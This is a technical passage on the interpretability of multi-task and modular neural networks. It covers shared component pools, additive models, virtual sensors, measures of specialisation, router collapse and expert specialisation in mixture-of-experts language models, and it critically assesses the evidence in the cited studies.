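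For the motor, adding the load component to the fault component gives (1, 0), which reads only the vibration. The new pool is (1, 0) and (0, 1), one component per sensor. The matrix M that makes this change has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the tasks' weights change as follows.

| Task | Weights on fault and load components | Weights on vibration and temperature components |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
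| Load estimate | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Wear | 2, 1 | 2, −1 |

The alarm and the load estimate have no component in common with the first pool, but both use the temperature component with the second. An engineer who wants to know whether the two tasks share anything would reach opposite conclusions depending on which network they examined, even though both networks always produce the same outputs.

Only the range of tasks that the pool can build stays the same, provided the tasks together use all its components. In this example that range is uninformative, because two components can build every pair of input weights. With 50 inputs and five components, the range would show something the tasks have in common.

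Favoring sparse weights narrows the choice of pool but does not settle it. The first pool needs four nonzero weights and the second needs five, so a method that favors zeros would choose the first over the second. But a pool whose components are the alarm and wear tasks, (1, −1) and (2, −1), also needs four. Alarm and wear take one weight each, and the load estimate takes two because it is −2 times the alarm component plus the wear component. A pool made of the load estimate and wear also needs four.

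More tasks can break the tie. If one added task depends only on the fault and another only on the load, the original pool needs six nonzero weights and the other two pools need seven each. Sparsity can therefore identify the components, assuming that enough tasks use only a few of them. In the extreme case, as in another method described in the overview, each task uses exactly one component, so the components are the tasks' own models.

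Even a unique sparse pool does not determine the scale of its components. Doubling a component and halving its weights leaves their product unchanged, so the size of a weight can be interpreted only after the engineer fixes the size of the components.

Another option is to require the components to have length 1 and be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This still permits any rotation of the pool, so (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) meet the requirement just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. The requirement can also exclude the most meaningful pool, since the fault component (1, −1) and the load component (0, 1) are not at right angles.

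An engineer who already knows what the components should be and what each one means can fix them before training. Training then determines only the weights, which are how much of each component a task uses. If no component is a combination of the others, each task has exactly one set of weights.

### Shared variable embeddings

The motor's tasks use the same sensors. In *Interpretable Multi-task Learning with Shared Variable Embeddings*, however, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2024) share a pool across tasks with no inputs in common, such as diagnosing heart disease and identifying a plant from the shape of its leaves. One network handles all of these tasks, so it needs a way to identify what each input number represents.

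Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk build on an earlier network that gives every column of every data set its own embedding, a list of trained numbers that identifies the column. They instead compose the embeddings of the input columns from a pool of 128 shared embeddings, c₁ to c₁₂₈, each with 128 numbers.

Column i starts with a raw embedding zᵢ of the same length. An attention step compares it with each member of the pool and turns the resulting scores into weights:

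p_ik = exp(zᵢ · c_k / √128) / Σ_m exp(zᵢ · c_m / √128)

This function is the softmax. The column's processed embedding is the mixture

eᵢ = Σ_k p_ik c_k

In attention terms, the raw embeddings are the queries, and the pool provides both the keys they are compared with and the values that go into the mixture.

An encoder then combines each column's value xᵢ with its processed embedding, and the network adds up the results for all the columns. This sum has the same length for a data set with three columns as for one with 262. Two decoders, g₁ and g₂, turn it into a prediction of output j:

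prediction_j = g₂(g₁(Σᵢ encoder(xᵢ, eᵢ)), z_j)

The second decoder receives the output's raw embedding z_j, which tells it what to predict. Outputs don't use the pool.

The attention step does not use the value xᵢ. The age column therefore has the same mixture of components for every patient, and an engineer can compute all the mixtures once, after training. These weights describe how the network identifies a column, not how much the column contributed to a prediction, so a column with an easily readable mixture could have no influence on the diagnosis.

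### Accuracy on 121 unrelated tasks

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk trained the network on UCI-121, a collection of 121 classification data sets with 3,490 input columns between them. The best test accuracy was 81.5 percent both with and without the pool, but only the version without it needed fine-tuning on each data set. A pooled version with sparse attention, which can set small weights to exactly zero, reached 81.9 percent. It reached its best score after 10,300 training steps, 36 percent fewer than the 16,200 steps for the ordinary pool.

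The pool evidently reduces accuracy little, if at all. But there is no good evidence that it improves accuracy, because the 81.9 percent was the best result from 14 sparse settings, which scored as low as 75.2. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk also trained the sparse version and the network without a pool twice each on a second collection. The sparse version scored 81.5 and 81.7 percent, and the network without a pool scored 81.7 and 81.9. On the 82 tasks in that collection that are not in UCI-121, the scores were 79.9 and 79.6 with the pool and 80.4 and 78.6 without it. The two runs without a pool differed by 1.8 points on those tasks, far more than the 0.4-point difference in the main comparison.

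### Matching components to concepts

To find out whether the components represent recognisable concepts, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk picked a shared embedding at random and listed the five columns whose processed embeddings were most similar to it. They looked up the subject area of each column's data set. The data repository assigns every set to one of 11 areas, such as biology or games, so the labels were not chosen to suit the model.

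They did this five times each for the ordinary pool and the sparse version, and drew five random groups of columns for comparison. The averages in the last column are calculated from their lists.

| How the five columns were chosen | Trials in which one area had a majority | Average number of areas |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to a component, ordinary attention | 3 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Similar to a component, sparse attention | 1 of 5 | 3.4 |
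| At random | 1 of 5 | 3.2 |

In the clearest trial, all five columns came from physics and chemistry, each from a different data set. They included a distance within a molecule, the energy in a frequency band and a measurement used to identify particles. Only one of the random groups had a majority of columns from a single area, and that area was "Other".

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk conclude that there seems to be a trade-off, with the ordinary pool easier to interpret and the sparse version more accurate. Neither finding is secure, because the interpretability result rests on five trials per method and the accuracy difference is only 0.4 points. They also argue that sparse components still match concepts better than random choice does, because the leading area was often tied with a related one, such as biology with medicine. But measured by the average number of areas, the sparse components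 were no more coherent than random groups.

The ordinary components may be less distinct than the best trial suggests. Columns from the same particle-physics data set were among the five most similar columns in three of the five trials. In one of those trials, the other four were medical. Labeling one of these components "physics" and another "medicine" is hard to justify if the same kind of measurement is close to both.

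The most widely shared components were even harder to name. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk counted a task as using a component if the component had a weight above 0.1 for at least one of the task's columns. On average, a task used about 12 of the 128 components. The five components used by the most tasks were shared across data sets from unrelated areas. One of them was used for credit applications, a chess endgame and the shapes of molecules. These components may capture something general that doesn't belong to any subject area, such as whether a column takes only a few values.

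### What sparsity and independence added

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk tried several restrictions that might make the components more distinct. The table gives the range of accuracy over the settings they tried.

| Restriction | Settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.5% |
| Sparse attention | 14 | 75.2–81.9% |
| Penalty for components that are not orthogonal | 5 | 71.4–74.5% |
| Penalty for low stable rank | 7 | 76.2–80.7% |
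| Penalty for low von Neumann entropy | 4 | 67.8–71.9% |

The sparse attention uses a function called α-entmax. At α = 1 it is the ordinary softmax, which gives every component some weight, and larger values of α produce more weights of zero. In most runs, training also adjusted α. The best run started at 1.05 and ended at 1.00, so its final network used ordinary softmax. The seven runs whose learned α ended clearly above 1, between 1.36 and 1.76, scored 78.6 to 81.1 percent. Holding α at 2 gave 75.2 percent. Sparsity may have helped early in training, but the final network is little evidence that sparse weights are more accurate.

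The orthogonality penalty compares the products of the pool's columns with those of a perfectly orthogonal matrix. Without the penalty, this set-up scored 75.5 percent, and all five penalty strengths lowered that score, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Most of the gap from 81.5 percent therefore has some other cause, perhaps the special starting values that this version required.

Stable rank is a milder measure of independence:

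stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / max σᵢ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the pool matrix, which measure how strongly the pool extends in each of 128 perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 128 if the pool extends equally in all of them and 1 if all the components lie along a single line. Without a penalty, the trained components were less independent than random vectors. The penalty made them more independent but lowered accuracy by at least 0.8 points. Von Neumann entropy, which also rises when the pool extends evenly in many directions, reduced accuracy the most.

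The concept test covered only the ordinary and sparse versions, so it is unclear whether more independent components are easier to name. Independence would not make the components unique, because a rotated pool is just as independent.

The softmax restricts the choice of pool because its weights must be positive and sum to 1, but different pools can still give identical predictions. Suppose each embedding were a single number, the pool contained 0 and 1, and a column had weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its processed embedding would be 0.8. A pool of −1 and 2 gives the same result with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the raw embedding can always take a value that yields these weights. The encoder receives 0.8 in both cases, but the column appears to depend mainly on one component with the first pool and almost equally on both with the second.

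The size of the pool isn't settled either. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk tried pools of 32 to 1,024 components with embeddings of 128 numbers, and accuracy varied between 76.9 and 81.9 percent with no steady trend. The choice of 128 components therefore doesn't show that the tasks involve about 128 concepts.

### Additive models with several curves per input

To extend their additive models to several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues give each input a small pool of sub-networks, and each task combines their curves with its own weights. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, write the prediction for task t as

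ŷ_t = β_t + Σᵢ f_ti(xᵢ), where f_ti(xᵢ) = Σ_m w_tim f_im(xᵢ)

Here f_im is the curve of sub-network m for input i, and w_tim is that curve's weight in task t. Vibration can therefore have one combined curve for the alarm and a different one for wear, and neither can change with temperature.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial tasks with three inputs. The first two inputs had the same effect in every task. The effect of the third was a curve h, a curve i or the sum h + i, each with a plus or a minus sign. With 2,500 training examples, the average mean squared error was 1.083 for separate additive models and 0.712 for the shared model. The shared model did better in 119 of 120 comparisons.

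Two sub-networks, one for h and one for i, would have been enough for the third input. A pool of h and h + i would work equally well, because i is the difference between them. With either pool, four tasks can use a single curve and the other two must combine both curves, so the pools are equally sparse and sparsity can't be used to choose between them. The model in the experiment had six sub-networks per input, which allowed far more alternative pools.

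Agarwal and colleagues see no need to examine the individual sub-networks, because each task has a single combined curve, f_ti, for each input. A stronger reason not to interpret the sub-networks is that they are not unique. Replacing the pool with an equivalent one changes their curves and weights but leaves f_ti exactly the same. The combined curve also fully describes what the model does with an input for a given task. Siems, Schambach and their colleagues point out that an engineer can store the combined curves as look-up tables and discard the network.

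Combined curves can also reveal differences between tasks. Agarwal and colleagues predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, and treated men and women as two tasks. The severity of the charge affected the predicted risk almost twice as much for women as for men. The curves for race also differed, with a lower predicted risk for Black women than for Black men. These differences weren't visible in a single model for both sexes, because men made up 81 percent of the data and the model's curves resembled the men's. The two models were about equally accurate. The curves show what the model learned from these records, which Agarwal and colleagues note may reflect racial bias.

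### Basis curves shared by all inputs

With a separate pool for every input, the model grows quickly as inputs are added. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, use one pool for all of them. A single network takes in one number and puts out 100 values, one for each basis curve h₁ to h₁₀₀. The curve for input i is

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ_k a_ik h_k(xᵢ)

To evaluate the vibration curve, the model feeds the vibration reading through the network and weights the 100 results. The temperature reading goes through the same network separately, so the vibration curve still depends only on vibration. But during training, the temperature records help shape the basis curves that vibration uses. The pool also ties the inputs to a common scale, since each basis curve gives the same output for a value of 0.5 whichever sensor it came from.

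An additive model with a separate sub-network for each input typically needs about 6,400 parameters per input. The basis model needs about 63,000 for the shared network and 101 for each input, so it is smaller when there are more than about ten inputs. It was also slightly more accurate in most comparisons. On California house prices, for example, its typical error was 0.564, compared with 0.572 for separate sub-networks.

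For several classes, Radenovic and colleagues multiply each input's curve by a weight for the class:

score_l = β_l + Σᵢ w_il fᵢ(xᵢ)

This is more restrictive than the version by Agarwal and colleagues. An input's curve can be taller, flatter or upside down for different classes, but it always has the same basic shape. If the alarm should respond only to strong vibration while wear rises steadily with it, no choice of weights can provide both curves. Using five networks, and so five sets of basis curves, removes this restriction. On a data set with seven types of forest, this change raised accuracy only from 73.7 to 74.4 percent and made the model five times as large.

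Like Agarwal and colleagues, Radenovic and colleagues plot the combined curve for each input rather than the basis curves. The basis curves would be a poor record of what the model uses. With the house-price data, for example, the model builds curves for eight inputs from 100 basis curves, so countless sets of weights give the same eight curves.

Sharing a pool makes the combined curves much more consistent between training runs than those of an ordinary additive model, which uses separate sub-networks. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on the house prices, with different random starting values. The curves' standard deviation between runs averaged 0.20 for the basis models and 0.99 for the ordinary ones, whose curves differed most where data were sparse. However, sharing doesn't remove concurvity between sensors whose readings always agree.

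### Virtual sensors and the signals they need

The members of a pool can't be recombined this freely if they are named physical signals. Researchers at Volkswagen, the Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz AI use such a pool in *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026). A virtual sensor estimates a quantity, such as the temperature of a motor's rotor, instead of measuring it physically. One Transformer computes all the virtual sensors and learns which of the available signals each one needs.

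Virtual sensor j has a relevance vector r_j with one number for every signal. The model multiplies these numbers in pairs and adds the products to the scores in every attention layer:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + r_j r_jᵀ) V

Q, K and V are the usual queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. All the relevance numbers start at 1, which adds the same amount to every score and so has no effect on the softmax. Training then changes them, and finally the model removes every signal whose relevance is below a threshold.

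A low relevance number only weakens a signal's influence, because the softmax still gives the signal some weight, whereas the estimate cannot depend on a signal the model has removed. However, if an engineer requests several virtual sensors together, the model keeps every signal that any of them needs, so the estimate of a battery's temperature may depend on a signal kept only for the motor's torque.

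To test the selection on a problem with a known answer, the researchers generated 1,000 random, uncorrelated signals and trained two virtual sensors to copy the 100th and the 200th. The model gave these two signals at least 4.22 times the relevance of any of the other 998, and each virtual sensor reproduced the right one. The method can therefore find a source among many irrelevant signals, but this is the easiest case for attribution because no other signal contained any of the same information.

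Signals in a real car overlap heavily. The researchers recorded 1,713 signals in an electric Audi over 287 hours of driving and trained 16 virtual sensors. Each virtual sensor kept 38 signals on average, and the mean squared error was 0.121, compared with 0.136 when the model used all the signals. With the same number of signals, selection by SHAP, a common post-hoc attribution method, gave an error of 0.209, selecting the signals most correlated with the target gave 0.267, and random selection gave 0.601.

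Experts found the selected signals plausible. For example, the virtual sensor for one motor's temperature relied on the other motor's temperature, motor speed and coolant temperature. The other motor's temperature is a good predictor because both motors work under similar conditions, so its selection doesn't imply that one motor heats the other.

The choice of signals mattered much less on data from 862 road-traffic sensors, where the learned selection had an error of 0.282 and a random one had 0.319. Many different sets of road sensors seem to contain nearly the same information, so the learned set may be only one of several that would work.

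The training schedule also affects which signals the virtual sensors appear to share. If all 16 train together at every step, their relevance vectors start out equal and receive identical updates, so they all end with the same list of signals. When the researchers trained one virtual sensor at a time on the traffic data, the lists had only 12.7 percent of their signals in common on average. They settled on training four at a time, chosen at random, as a compromise between speed and separation of the lists. The overlap between two lists therefore depends partly on the training schedule and doesn't directly measure how much the two tasks have in common.

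## Whether separate parts take on separate functions

A network's structure is the pattern of its connections, which an engineer can read from the design. Its functions are the jobs its parts do after training, such as detecting faults or estimating load. Structure and function don't have to match. The motor's network could have two sub-networks, with few connections between them, that both learn to estimate load. It could also have no divisions and still use different units for faults and for load.

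Specialisation is the degree to which one part of a network performs a function and the other parts do not. The wiring of a masked expert network fixes which sensors an expert can depend on, and the weights in a component pool show which components each task uses. Neither determines what a part does, so that has to be measured after training.

### Measuring what a part does

Suppose sub-network A receives the vibration reading, sub-network B receives the temperature reading, and some connections link the two. Together they detect faults and estimate load. An engineer who suspects that A specialises in faults can look for several signs.

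| Method | Sign that A specialises in faults | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Switching A off ruins the fault alarm but not the load estimate | A may only pass on a signal that B needs |
| Decoding | A probe recovers fault severity from A's units, but not load | The network may not use what the probe finds |
| Correlation | A's activity is similar for motors with equal faults and different loads | A may respond to something that merely accompanies faults |
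| Weight mask | The few weights that suffice to detect faults lie mostly in A | A mask can find a working set of weights even in an untrained network |
| Variance by input | A's units vary with the vibration reading and hardly at all with temperature | The variance identifies a unit's input, not its job |

Unlike the fixed masks that block a sensor, the weight masks in the table are learned after the network has been trained. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network, give every weight an on-off switch, and train only the switches to perform one task with as few weights as possible. The weights that stay on are the part of the network that performs the task.

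Most of these methods can yield a score for how strongly a sub-network is linked to its own job and another for how strongly it is linked to its neighbour's. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, combine the two scores into one number:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

If a probe on A is right 90 percent of the time about faults and 30 percent of the time about load, the result is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A value of 0 means A is linked equally to both tasks.

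### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman built a network whose structure and task favoured specialisation. Each of its two 100-neuron sub-networks receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to return one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they are both odd or both even. Each sub-network could therefore recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

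All the neurons within a sub-network are connected, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the sub-networks exists. The modularity score Q is the share of connections that lie inside the sub-networks, minus the half that would lie there by chance:

Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every neuron is connected to every other, and its maximum is 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by decoding, correlation and weight masks.

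| Q | Connections in each direction, out of 10,000 | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | About 1,760 | Little or none on any measure |
| 0.40 | About 1,110 | The weight-mask measure starts to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | About 100 | Decoding and correlation start to rise |
| 0.4999 | 1 | High on all three measures |

A network with a high modularity score (Q) can therefore still have parts that do much the same work. The threshold of 0.49 is less extreme than it sounds, because Q hardly changes at this end of the scale. Reducing the connections between the parts from 100 to one raises Q by only 0.01. At 0.49, each neuron still receives about one connection from the other part, which is far more than is needed to carry one bit.

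A probe with access to all 100 neurons recognised the digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random, the same problem seen with the untrained EEG networks. Béna and Goodman therefore placed a bottleneck of five neurons before the output and probed only those.

A later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), repeats the test with 25 neurons per sub-network, using ablation instead of weight masks. Specialisation was again weak even at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

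In the later experiments, sub-networks specialised more when they had few neurons, few connections to each other, or a bottleneck before the output. When both sub-networks received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then makes the other easier to predict. This suggests weaker specialisation for the motor, whose vibration and temperature both rise with load.

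Specialisation can change while the network processes a single example, so measuring it only once, at the end of processing, would miss these changes. When the sub-networks had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange signals. When only one digit was visible at first, both sub-networks specialised in that digit until the other appeared.

These networks are tiny and their task is artificial, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to other designs. In those designs too, though, sparse connections are weak evidence that the parts of a network have taken on separate functions.

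### Separate parts in an undivided network

Training can also create separate parts in a network that has no built-in divisions. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, feed two or three unrelated images into an image network at once and train it to classify each one at its own output. Only the first and last layers differ from those of an ordinary network, which adds 0.03 percent to the number of weights. After training, they feed in copies of a single image and average the outputs, which gives the benefit of several networks with about the computation of one.

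To see whether the images stay apart inside the network, they measured how much each unit's value a varies when one image changes:

V₁ = average over x₂ of [variance of a as x₁ changes]

and V₂ with the images swapped. With two images, every unit varied with one of them and hardly at all with the other. With three, this was true of almost all units.

The likely reason is that the images were unrelated, so information about one was useless for classifying the other. When Havasi and colleagues gave the network the same image at both inputs for part of the training, the sub-networks could share features. When several outputs shared one input throughout training, their predictions were nearly identical. This agrees with what Béna and Goodman found for related digits.

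The separation is impressive, but a variance near zero is not a guarantee about what each sub-network depends on. The separation also does not give the sub-networks different functions. They all classify images and differ only in which input they classify.

Csordás and colleagues used weight masks and found the same duplication. They trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder would have been enough, because the feedforward network received only one pair at a time. They then trained a mask to find the weights for each sum.

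| Weights left in the feedforward network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those the mask selects for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Removing the weights for the first sum barely affected the second, so the network had learned to add twice. Recurrent networks did the same.

In a second test, a network learned both to add and to multiply the same numbers, using shared inputs and outputs. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. In their image classifiers, some weights mattered almost exclusively for one class.

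A network can learn the same adder twice, so finding separate weights for the motor's front and rear bearings wouldn't imply that the two bearings fail in different ways. The network may have learned the same fault detector twice.

### Routers that have to learn the assignment

Other networks choose their modules afresh for each example, through a router that trains along with them. The hope is that each module will end up with one kind of example. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data where the right division of labour is known. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers and a label c that selects one of R rules:

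y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

With two rules, for instance, c = 1 might call for the sum of the numbers and c = 2 for their difference. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, so a perfect solution assigns one module to each rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single undivided network
- modules with a router that receives the numbers and the label
- modules with a router that receives only the label
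- modules with the correct assignment fixed in advance

They measured collapse, the tendency to leave modules unused, from the share p(m) of the work that goes to each module m:

collapse = 1 − R × (smallest p(m))

If four modules share the work equally, this score is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one module is never used, the score is 1. But a router that picks modules at random also scores 0, although its modules don't specialise in anything. Mittal and colleagues therefore measured how far the routing was from a one-to-one match between modules and rules as well.

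In about 20,000 trained models, the fixed assignment performed best in most comparisons. Modules with a learned router usually outperformed the undivided network, but often only slightly. Both collapse and the mismatch with the rules got worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when dividing the work well among modules helped most. With only a few rules, the undivided network sometimes did as well or better.

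The router that received only the label did somewhat better than the one that also received the numbers, but still much worse than the fixed assignment. This is the most telling result, because that router only had to send each label to a different module. The modules were capable of the perfect solution, but training did not find it.

### How collapse feeds on itself

Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, attribute collapse to feedback between a router and its modules. A module that happens to start slightly better gets more examples. The extra training improves it, so it gets still more examples, and the others never catch up.

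Suppose half of all motors last 4 years and half last 10, and each of two modules can predict only one number. The best solution is for one module to predict 4 and the other 10. But if they start at 6 and 0, 6 is closer for both kinds of motor, so the router sends every motor to the first module. Training moves that module's prediction to 7, the average. For the short-lived motors, the first module is now off by 3 years and the second, still at 0, is off by 4. The router therefore keeps sending them to the first module, although a little training on them would move the second module's prediction to 4.

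Trying other modules now and then can break the cycle, but at first it makes the predictions worse. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that slowing down the router's learning often stabilises the early stage of training. Another common remedy is to penalise uneven use of the modules. This keeps all of them in use, but as the random router shows, equal use doesn't make them specialise.

### Sparse competition between modules

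Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, do without a separate router. They divide the 512 neurons of a layer into modules, usually four, and let only the module with the strongest overall response to an image pass on its output. A softmax turns the strengths of the responses into probabilities q, and training adds the following term to the usual error:

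average of H(q) over the images − H(average of q)

Here H is the entropy, which is 0 if one module has all the probability and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if four modules share it equally. If every image clearly selects one module and all four are selected equally often, the term is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its lowest value. If all the images clearly select the same module, the term is 0 − 0 = 0. If the responses are always equal, the term is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. Training therefore favours both clear choices and even use of the modules. The term does not use the images' class labels.

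The main test used photographs from 100 classes. Rossigneux and Haroun measured the mutual information between an image's class and the module that responded most strongly to it. This value is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most 1.39 for four modules. They also removed one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes to which it usually responded most strongly with the drop on all other classes. The table gives results for the second of three hidden layers. The removal test used one training run per design, and in those runs the third layer also had modules.

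| Design | Accuracy | Mutual information | Loss on own classes, in points | Loss on other classes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary network, same four-way division | 58.8% | 0.04 | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Penalty on connections between modules | 57.7% | 0.05 | 37.4 | 15.5 |

Competition was a clear success as measured by mutual information, though it lowered accuracy by about one point. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 modules, the method reached 56.8 percent accuracy, compared with 51.0 percent for a learned router with a penalty for uneven use.

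The removal test is less flattering. The gap between own and other classes was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network, whose modules are just arbitrary blocks of neurons. Removing the block that responds most strongly to a class probably hurts that class most in any network, so a gap of this size is no evidence that competition created specialists. In the third layer the gaps were 18.2 and 6.8 points, which does favour competition. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.77, but the losses it lists, 19.90 and 13.13, differ by 6.77.)

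Mutual information indicates whether the module selected for an image predicts the image's class, while ablation indicates whether removing that module impairs the network more on some classes than on others. The modules also aren't fully separate in structure, because they all receive input from the whole previous layer and, in the version tested here, neighbouring modules can share neurons.

### Subjects and experts in language models

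Many large language models now contain modules with a learned router. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer of this kind has a set of modules called experts. For every token, the router scores the experts and activates a few of them, for instance 8 out of 128. The output is the weighted sum

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for experts that the router leaves out. The name suggests specialists in medicine or law, but the design doesn't require any such division. The input x is the token's hidden state, a list of numbers that earlier layers have already mixed with information from the preceding text.

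Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the multiple-choice questions of a standard test into nine subject areas, from mathematics to business and law. For each area, they listed the experts with the largest average weights in three models. For each pair of areas, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list, and the average was about 0.87. Two lists of eight experts that share seven would score only 7/9 ≈ 0.78, so most pairs of areas had nearly identical lists. This was true even in a model with two additional experts that are always active and meant to handle the general work.

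Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found much more specialisation by looking inside the experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25 percent for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent for random selections.

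Between 13 and 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons selected for only one kind of text. These experts also received more tokens from that kind of text than from others, by 3.7 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The same expert usually served several kinds of text, so a label such as "medical expert" would leave out much of what the expert does.

The two teams' disagreement probably comes largely from their choice of text and tokens, not of models, since both examined Qwen3-30B-A3B and a version of OLMoE. Wang, Xu and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of a question. In a multiple-choice test, the model is about to choose an answer at that point, so it may well use the same experts whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues counted all tokens and compared more varied material, including computer code and Chinese. They also found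 that, for the same subject, the neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35 percent on average, whereas two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60 percent.

### Labels for individual experts

Subject matter may be the wrong way to label experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. They had one language model describe each expert from texts on which that expert was highly active, and another check the description on new texts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites similar evidence that experts in Qwen1.5-MoE specialise in particular relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Zhou and colleagues found the weakest link between experts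 and kinds of text in the same model. The two results are compatible because an expert on capitals would be useful in history, geography and casual conversation.

Descriptions based on the moments when an expert is most active can be too narrow, as can the labels for image features in B-cos networks. Herbst and colleagues also report that single neurons in experts match single concepts better than neurons in ordinary models do. Their comparison somewhat favours the experts. They used the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances per layer, while an ordinary model had one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

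Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that experts need to have a nameable job at all. A router computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state h by a matrix P, so for two tokens

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h − h′‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any list of numbers. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores and will usually go to the same experts. The reverse doesn't hold, because P can give very different hidden states the same scores. An expert's tokens may have little in common that a person would recognise.

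Labels for experts can fail. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers the experts increasingly differed. Some prompts on unrelated topics activated nearly identical experts while the model processed them, but different ones once it began to answer. A label based on prompts may therefore not describe what an expert does when the model generates text.

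### Experts with an assigned subject

An engineer can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning each part a subject before training. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* describes DeMix layers, in which each expert is assigned to a specific domain of text while the attention layers serve all domains. Another design automatically sorts the training text into clusters, trains a separate language model on each cluster, and combines a few of these models for each new input. Such fixed assignments seem to be the exception. According to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), multi-task systems usually encourage specialisation through the router and additional training penalties, without strictly limiting which tasks an expert may serve.

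A fixed assignment prevents collapse because it guarantees every expert a share of the training. It also makes the label true in one sense, since the medical expert has learned from medical text. But the shared attention layers learn from all the other text too, and they shape all of the expert's input. The label doesn't identify the expert's function either, because medical and legal texts use much of the same grammar, and the two experts may each have learned it separately, as the small networks did with addition.
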